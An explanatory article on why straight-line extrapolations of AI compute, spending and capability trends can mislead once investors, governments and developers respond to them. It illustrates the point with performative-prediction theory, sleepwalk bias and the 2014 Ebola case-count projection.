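# Static extrapolation in AI forecasting: what trend lines miss when investors, governments and developers respond

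## What is a static extrapolation of AI progress?

A static extrapolation is a forecast that extends a measured growth rate into the future on the assumption that nobody changes behaviour because of it. AI forecasts often take this form. Much of their data comes from two research groups. Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, and METR tests what AI systems can do. Forecasters extend the growth rates that such groups publish by a few years or a decade.

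In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat trend extrapolation as one of four main forecasting methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that tie AI progress to computing power. They like that it starts from observable data, and they note that similar methods worked reasonably well for computer chips. Their main reservation is that extending a trend assumes continuity, and so misses a breakthrough or a plateau. Breakthroughs are hard to foresee by any method, but some trends break because the people whose decisions produce the growth look at the trend and decide differently.

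### Exponential growth and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor over every period of a given length. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computation and doubles that amount every six months. After one year it uses 400 units, after two years 1,600 and after five years 102,400. Its computation has a doubling time of six months and grows by a factor of four each year. In general, a quantity that starts at Q and grows by a factor g each year reaches Q × g^t after t years, and its doubling time in years is log 2 divided by log g.

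On an ordinary chart, this series looks almost flat and then rises steeply. Forecasters usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. Forecasters need to estimate the slope carefully because small differences compound. Fourfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by about one million over ten years, while fivefold annual growth multiplies it by nearly ten million.

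### What forecasters extend

Static extrapolations most often start with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, tracks it together with spending and chip sales. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The METR researcher David Rein gives examples of such tasks in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Guessing which of a few files contains a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled components takes about eight hours. Rein also extends the trend backwards from the best models at the time of the interview, which had a horizon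 of about two hours. A doubling every seven months implies a horizon of one hour in early 2025 and 30 minutes in spring 2024.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
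| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon at 50 percent success, 2019 to 2025 | about 3.3× | 7 months | AXRP |

Two other measures do not double. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Researchers also report it as log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of this loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to those figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

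The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. Forecasters need such an index because scores on any single benchmark eventually approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on one widely used test of academic knowledge rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, and they cannot go above 100. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 159. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This trend is a straight line on an ordinary chart, but how much capability one point represents depends on the statistical model behind the index.

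Forecasters who extend different measures can reach very different forecasts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved enormously. Anyone who had extended that loss curve in late 2025 would have predicted almost no progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss does not capture that stage at all, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

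Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. Long horizons are also hard to estimate precisely. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this partly to the small number of very long tasks in METR's test suite. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3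 to 66 hours.

The trend's slope seems more robust than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, that would move the date at which the trend line crosses a given threshold by about eight months.

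After choosing a measure, a forecaster still has to choose which curve to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four capability measures and checked how well each predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which a forecaster who had assumed a straight line from the start would have missed.

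### Tenfold a year, taken apart

In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They start with "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Halving the number of calculations needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of machines. They estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three annual rates. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Tenfold annual growth for a decade would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion copies, more than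 the number of people alive.

Each of the three numbers is a record of what particular people did.

For the hardware rate to hold, chip designers and manufacturers must keep finding improvements, which takes more and more effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The industry made that effort partly because of the trend itself. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. Hardware also doesn't improve at a steady annual rate. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

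People have to do the most to sustain the investment trend. Cloud companies, and the shareholders and lenders behind them, must commit 2.5 times as much money each year as the year before. "Nobody changes behaviour" therefore has an odd meaning here, because a company that only repeats last year's record spending has already broken the trend. Sarma and colleagues put the yearly AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. Seven years of growth at that rate would take it to about $180 trillion, well above the world economy's current annual output.

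Training compute depends on spending in the same way. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to larger budgets, and less of it to better hardware. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI estimated that each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and got 1.41 times as much speed from each chip. Only the gain in speed comes from the chip industry. Runs also cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, since a three-month run that lengthened at that pace would take more than two years by the fifth year.

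The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the developers' own staff. Genewein and colleagues attribute it mostly to many small improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the split may differ at the frontier. If the split holds there, maintaining the threefold rate depends at least as much on people continuing to collect and filter better text as on improving model design.

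Separating the factors also shows how much each one affects the total. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where investment stops growing and only hardware and algorithms improve. The cost of running a given AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. That is huge, but ten thousand times smaller than ten billion. They also cite an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress for modern models. Using 6 instead of 3 would double the annual rate and multiply the ten-year total by about a thousand.

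Forecasters who multiply the factors also implicitly assume that each can change without affecting the others. But if investors cut back, researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and algorithmic progress might well slow too.

### Projection and prediction

Genewein and colleagues introduce their ten-year total with the word "assume" and stress that each factor is uncertain. They also list seven possible bottlenecks, including investment that cannot keep pace and a deliberate slowdown after accidents or a public backlash. Their factor of ten billion is a baseline projection, which describes what would happen under fixed assumptions and is meant for comparison, not as a prediction. If investors pulled back in 2028, the assumptions would no longer hold, but the arithmetic would still be correct. Someone who had predicted the same number would be wrong, because a prediction has to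 account for whatever is likely to matter, including what other people do.

Epoch AI has made the same distinction for training compute. It recommended growth of four to five times a year as a "baseline for expectations", which forecasters should then adjust for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. That second step is easy to skip. The group's own dashboard follows its list of growth rates with a prediction, that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Readers then tend to repeat a short figure such as "tenfold a year" without the assumptions behind it, which take longer to state. Government budget estimates have the same problem.

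Forecasters sometimes turn a trend into a prediction deliberately and explain their reasoning. In January 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra reasoned that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run rate, Cotra raised the figure to 24 hours and used it as the median forecast. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The forecast soon looked too low. The stated adjustment was a choice between an older and a newer slope, not a judgement about how anyone would react to the trend.

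Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to ask how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic conditions, which a static extrapolation leaves out.

### Responses, and two ways to be wrong

A response is a change in what investors, governments or developers do because of the trend or a forecast of it. Many other things can bend a trend line, such as a shortage of good training text. A decision to pay for synthetic data because that shortage threatens growth is a response. Responses can also keep a trend going, as chip companies' responses did with Moore's law. The measured rate then already reflects past responses, and anyone who extends it assumes that people will keep reacting as they have.

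Investors, including the large cloud companies, decide how much money goes into chips and data centres. Governments can subsidise or restrict that construction, or delay it by requiring permits. Developers, the few companies that train the leading models, choose how quickly to develop them and in which direction, and they see their own results before outside forecasters do. They may also publish a trend to change it. For example, Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures to help developers agree on shared safety measures, and Kaplan responded twelve days later by releasing Anthropic's.

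A forecaster who ignores responses can make a size error, getting the direction of a change right but its amount or date wrong. For example, they might expect chip sales to grow 2.5 times next year, but sales grow 1.8 times. If sales shrink instead, the forecaster has made a direction error.

Direction errors also include forecasts that get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects a limit on pretraining loss to make AI development safer. Lorica reports that Anthropic has pointed out that developers under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with keeping models to their developers' intentions. Developers could also use the time to find better training methods. If these responses added more danger than the limit removed, the limit would make AI development less safe, even though loss stopped falling as the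 forecaster expected.

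## How can ignoring responses reverse a forecast's direction?

Forecasters can write the effect of a limit on pretraining loss, or of anything else that people respond to, as a sum:

total effect = direct effect + (size of response × effect of each unit of response)

In an invented example, the limit directly removes 10 units of danger, and each research team that developers move to other training methods adds 3 units. If developers move two teams, the total effect is −10 + (2 × 3) = −4. The limit still makes AI development safer, but by less than half as much as a forecaster who ignored the response would predict. If developers move four teams, the total is −10 + (4 × 3) = +2, so the limit makes development more dangerous and the same forecaster would get the direction wrong.

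The limit's net effect changes sign once developers move more than three and a third teams. Someone who expects them to move between two and five teams can't tell whether the limit would help, even with a perfect measurement of its direct effect. People who extrapolate trends tend to work on measuring the trend better, which would not settle the question in a case like this.

### Three responses to the same trend

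The sum also leaves out time, which matters because people often respond late. Let x be the number of times annual spending on AI chips has doubled since some starting year. A static line adds one doubling a year, so after three years x is 3 and spending has grown eightfold. Each variant below adds a response to that line. The parameters are invented.

Suppose investors become more cautious as spending rises, and each period their caution removes half a doubling of growth for every doubling so far. If x(t) is the number of doublings so far, then x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − 0.5x(t). Starting from zero, x goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off near 2, where the caution cancels the underlying growth. Spending never exceeds four times its starting level. The static line is far too high, but it correctly forecasts a rise in spending, so this is a size error.

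If investors respond twice as strongly but a year late, perhaps because they have already signed contracts for data centres, then x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − x(t−1), and x goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. Spending doubles in each of the first two years, stays flat in the third, and halves in each of the next two. By the fifth year it is back where it started, while the static line shows 32-fold growth. The static forecast therefore gets the direction wrong in the fourth and fifth years, when it shows spending rising but spending actually falls.

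A response can also reinforce the trend. If x(t) is the number of times spending has doubled after t years, and every doubling persuades rival companies to raise their own budgets, then x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + 0.5x(t). Starting from zero, x rises to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 over three years. Spending has then grown about 27-fold, and the static line is too low.

| Year | Static line | Immediate response | Delayed, stronger response | Reinforcing response |
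|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.88 | 1 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 0 | 13.19 |

With the delayed response, spending follows the static line exactly for two years. A forecaster who checked their record then would find no error, and might well become more confident just before the trend turned.

The delay contributes more to the fall than the strength of the response does. If investors respond at full strength but without the delay, x goes to 1 and stays there. If they respond at half strength with the delay, x rises to 2.5 and then falls back below 2. In the second case, investors are still acting on last year's lower figure when spending passes the level at which they would have stopped, so they overshoot and later have to cut.

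In the reinforcing case, spending in the fifth year would be more than 9,000 times the starting level. Nobody could finance that, so a response like this has to weaken eventually. A measured slope also already includes the effects of past reinforcement, so a forecaster who adds competition between companies may be counting the same response twice. The forecaster needs to know whether people will start to respond differently from before.

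### When people respond to the forecast

The investors in these examples react to spending, but people also react to forecasts, which then help cause the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of research on such forecasts, gives two everyday examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

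The sociologist Robert Merton described self-defeating forecasts, which prompt people to prevent what was predicted, in 1936. He later coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the opposite. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives a self-defeating example: warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation helped spur the advances in farming that have since made it unlikely. A published forecast of rapid AI progress might speed that progress by persuading investors to buy more chips, but also slow it by persuading a government to restrict them.

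Some economists concluded that accurate public forecasts were impossible. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). The paper separated private forecasts, which nobody else sees, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast can still come true. Herbert Simon concluded the same year that public election forecasts could also be accurate.

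An invented example shows how it can. A forecaster wants to predict next year's spending on data centres in some country, in billions of dollars. With no published forecast, companies would spend 10. But they worry about building too much, so every extra billion in the forecast leads them to cancel half a billion of construction:

outcome = 10 − 0.5 × forecast

If companies would spend 10 without a published forecast, but reduce that by half of whatever forecast is published, a private forecast of 10 is correct. Publishing it lowers spending to 5. If spending last year was 7, the forecaster's prediction of a rise contributes to a fall. To be right in public, the forecaster needs a fixed point, which is a number F for which F = 10 − 0.5F. The solution is about 6.67, and companies that read that forecast spend that amount.

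Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true after people respond to it, always exists if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast comes true wherever it does.

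Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some, including Henshel in 1995, think people's reactions are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies. Separately, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

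The objection about continuity has some force for AI, because laws and investment rules often contain thresholds. Suppose a government will ban large training runs only if an official forecast puts the chance of a serious accident at 50 percent or more, and that the accident is certain without the ban and impossible with it. No forecast the government publishes can be right, because a forecast of 50 percent or more leads to a ban that prevents the accident, and a lower one leaves the accident certain to happen.

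### Forecasts that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges high-risk borrowers more interest. The higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's prediction changes the data it collects next. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but the retrained model changes lending decisions again, so the bank may have to keep retraining.

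They call a model "performatively stable" if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Their main theorem is that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people don't react too strongly to changes in the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. A large γ means that the penalty for error curves upward steeply as the model moves away from its best setting, so that setting moves less when the data shift. A large β means that a shift in the data can change the slope of the penalty a lot.

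For a forecast of a single number, with the usual squared error as the penalty, γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. In the data centre example, ε is 0.5. Suppose the forecaster first publishes 10, then always publishes the previous outcome as the next forecast. The forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88, and their distance from 6.67 halves at every step. If companies instead cancelled a billion for every billion in the forecast, ε would be 1 and the forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever, even though a forecast of 5 would have been right. Researchers have since developed ways to reduce these swings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one that uses results from several earlier rounds of training instead of only the latest. In the alternating example, averaging the last two outcomes gives 5.

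A stable forecast can still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find public predictions that match outcomes on average, even when people's reactions change abruptly, if they may choose at random among several predictions. However, such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the accident example, the forecaster could toss a coin each year and publish either 49 or 50 percent. Accidents would then happen in about half of all years, close to the published odds. The forecaster's record would look excellent, but the forecasts wouldn't help a government prevent accidents.

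Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster whose predictions change outcomes can reduce error either by learning more about how people behave now or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An outside research group has little power to steer chip spending, but a company has a great deal of power over its own, so a correct forecast of its own spending is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

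AI forecasters can use the theorem as a warning more easily than as a method. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. A bank can observe thousands of loans and retrain its model every month, but a forecaster of total AI investment sees only one outcome a year, and after a few years investors may be reacting to forecasts differently.

The economist Robert Lucas raised a closely related problem in 1976. Governments were using statistical models, fitted to past data, to compare economic policies. Lucas argued that the patterns in those data depended on what people had expected under the old policy. A new policy would change people's expectations and behavior, so the patterns would no longer hold and the models could fail when governments used them to compare policies. Perdomo places the problem of predictions that affect their own outcomes at the heart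 of this "Lucas critique", which changed how economists built models of the whole economy.

For AI, the critique applies most directly to forecasts about new policies. Training compute grew at its past rate under particular laws and while investors expected particular returns. A forecaster who used that rate to estimate compute under a new, strict licensing law would make the mistake Lucas described. The critique is a much weaker objection to extending the trend another year under unchanged policy, because the expectations behind the trend may not have changed either.

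### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters who leave out responses are likely to be too pessimistic about disasters more often than too optimistic. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters do err in this direction because they underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome, in effect expecting them to sleepwalk into it. Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and the Y2K computer bug.

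Schubert suggests two reasons why forecasters ignore responses. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. People also don't clearly separate predictions from warnings, which state what will happen if nobody acts. A warning may not move anyone if everyone expects somebody to act. Outright predictions of disaster are more alarming, which may be why people make them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing conditional predictions instead. Forecasters who do this can stay accurate, but if Schubert is right, they may lose some influence.

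The evidence for the bias is thin. Readers of Schubert's essay replied with disasters that people did fail to prevent, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. One of them noted that a real test would need a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble. Schubert answered that the claim is about averages, and later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

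- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see it coming.
- It seems less urgent than other concerns.
- Conflict, or the hope that others will bear the cost, prevents cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than it first appeared.

Schubert named human-level AI as a possible example of a disaster that is hard to see coming, and several of the other conditions could also apply to it. Someone who accepts the bias as a general tendency could therefore still expect people to respond too little to AI.

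Responses can also shrink the difference between the outcomes of two policies. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster recalls overestimating how much worse Covid would be in countries without lockdowns. People who feared hospitalisation changed their behaviour without a government order. A forecaster who compares AI development with and without a regulation could likewise overestimate the regulation's effect if developers would have become more careful anyway.

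### The 2014 Ebola projection

A well-documented Ebola forecast allows a partial test of these ideas. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, which projected cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Their spreadsheet model tracked people through infection, incubation and about six days of infectiousness, and they fitted it to cases reported up to late August. Total cases were doubling about every 20 days. If the trend continued without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two countries would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. Because officials were probably missing many cases, the team multiplied this figure by 2.5, which gave 1.4 million.

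By 21 January the two countries had reported 18,818 cases, so the projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 29 times too high. Comparing reported cases with the 1.4 million exaggerates the error, because only the 1.4 million includes a correction for missed cases.

The projection also got the direction of new cases in Liberia wrong. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, estimated how many people each patient infected there. The number was well above one until mid-August and had fallen below one by the third week of September. The outbreak shrank from then on, but in the projection it kept growing into January.

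CDC had not presented the figure as a prediction. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out the planned measures. They also suggested limiting such extrapolations to about three months, though their own ran for almost five. International Business Times (2014) reported that CDC's director was optimistic on the day of publication that the worst case would not happen, but its headline began "Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014: 1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January". When CDC released lower estimates the following January, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier ones had looked at what could happen "if nothing were done".

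The figure was therefore a baseline projection, but it would still be a bad one if the epidemic would have stayed much smaller anyway.

According to CDC's own account, the response deserves most of the credit. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report that the projection was one reason US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. The paper also cites an estimate that treatment units, community care centres and safer burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. That is a small fraction of the gap of more than 500,000 cases, but each prevented case also prevented the later infections it would have led to. The estimate is less certain than it looks, though, because it depends on a judgement about how many cases there would have been without the measures,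 which is the point in dispute.

Evidence from Lofa County in Liberia points to changes in ordinary people's behaviour. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes simulations that included the actual expansion of treatment units. When the researchers fitted their model to data from June and July and assumed no change in behaviour, half of the simulations produced at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, more than all of Liberia had reported by the following January. When they added gradually rising awareness of the disease, the model fitted the data very well. An extra adjustable factor usually improves a model's fit, so the result is only moderate support for the behavioural explanation.

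CDC's projection may have helped to bring in the aid that ended the epidemic, but it can't have caused the first fall in new infections in Liberia, which was already under way at about the time the projection appeared. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* reports that by 28 September, "no change" forecasts for Liberia had been too high for six weeks running, and those weeks began before CDC published its projection. Liberians who avoided the sick or changed how they buried the dead were responding to the epidemic they could see around them.

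Part of the gap was due to model error. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) found in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that most models overestimated the outbreak, partly because they left out behaviour change and partly because they missed how cases clustered. Ebola spreads through close contact, and more than 70 percent of infections came from relatives. A patient's family and carers are soon all exposed, and the virus then has fewer new people to reach, so most local outbreaks slowed after a few rounds of infection. This slowing was hard to see in national totals, which looked exponential because new districts kept having their first cases as older outbreaks faded.

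Uekermann and colleagues tested whether unequal risk could explain the early end without any response. In their model, a small group of people had very high risk, and the epidemic slowed once the virus had infected most of them. The model matched the national totals well, but only if this group had more than 1,000 times the ordinary risk and accounted for nearly half of all cases. Health workers, the obvious candidates, had about 100 times the ordinary risk and made up less than a tenth of cases. The researchers concluded that unequal risk was unlikely to be the whole explanation, and favoured the idea that people became more careful once Ebola had reached their own community.

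CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September. If cases had then doubled every 20 days, they would have reached roughly 390,000 by 20 January. Doubling every 30 days would have produced about 106,000, almost three quarters fewer but still more than five times the actual number. A moderate error in the growth rate therefore can't explain the whole miss. Exponential growth must have stopped altogether, and immunity was not the reason, because fewer than 0.2 percent of people in the region had caught the disease by then.

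The 550,000 figure was probably too high even as a baseline, because the model ignored clustering. Caution and clustering slow an outbreak in much the same way, so nobody can reliably say what percentage of the slowdown each caused. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale aid arrived. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to both caution and clustering. The detailed district data that showed the slower growth became public only in November, after the main surge had passed.

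## How well have simple trend lines predicted AI progress?

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters who extended long-run trends in AI capability mostly predicted too little progress. Nearly every capability measure kept rising, so they rarely got the direction wrong, and most of their mistakes were about the size of the increase. The forecasts that predicted too much progress usually assumed that the trends would steepen sharply, or applied benchmark trends to everyday work.

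### Time horizons

When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this.

Results from later models confirmed the faster pace. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a doubling time of four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's newest estimate, from November 2026, as 3.6 months.

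GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the horizon had then doubled every seven months, as in the older trend, it would have reached about ten and a half hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months would have taken it to about 33 hours. Faisal reports that by then the best models could complete tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. The older trend line was therefore almost four times too low, and would not have reached 40 hours until January 2028. The comparison is approximate because METR added much longer tasks to its test suite in the meantime.

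The speed-up doesn't look like an artifact of the time-horizon scale. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress would have looked unusually fast while models were crossing that range. But GPT-5 was already well past it in August 2025, and the rise from its horizon to about 40 hours still implies a doubling about every 3.6 months. Another bias could hide part of the speed-up. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more capable people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

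The trend mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on millions of checkable problems, but they have no comparable way to train it to choose a good research question, so there is little reason to expect the same doubling time for both kinds of task.

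### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

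| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
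| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |

Todd blames the slow forecasts partly on the fact that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. The forecasts of the 80 percent time horizon fit this explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes, which would grow to about 2.2 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months and 7.7 hours if it doubled every four. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, close to the old trend. Todd predicted 6, which looked about right by October.

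Todd's second mistake was to misread the scale of benchmark scores. When models improve steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Someone who expects a score of 10 percent to rise next to 12 percent will greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the stated range of uncertainty, and the two that missed were both much too slow. Both misses would have been smaller if Todd had mechanically extended the most recent growth rate. The results are therefore evidence against cautious human judgement at least as much as against trend lines, though the sample is small. Todd also expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output so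 far.

The forecast for the maths problem failed instead because there was no series of earlier AI solutions to extend. The December 2024 survey asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of an AI solution to such a problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced one 21 months after the survey, for the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

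In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) had warned about gaps of this kind, arguing that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. Andrew Ng's 2016 list of important AI capabilities did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Erdil's main target was the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu took the roughly 20 percent of work that language models could affect, assumed that 23 percent of it would be worth automating, and multiplied the result by a cost saving of about 15 percent. Erdil accepts this estimate for a technology that does the same tasks as the language models of 2024, only better. But the estimate keeps the list of tasks fixed for a decade, during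 which AI is likely to learn many new ones.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. In it, AI takes over programming, then speeds up AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its forecast curves therefore steepen over time, unlike a static extrapolation.

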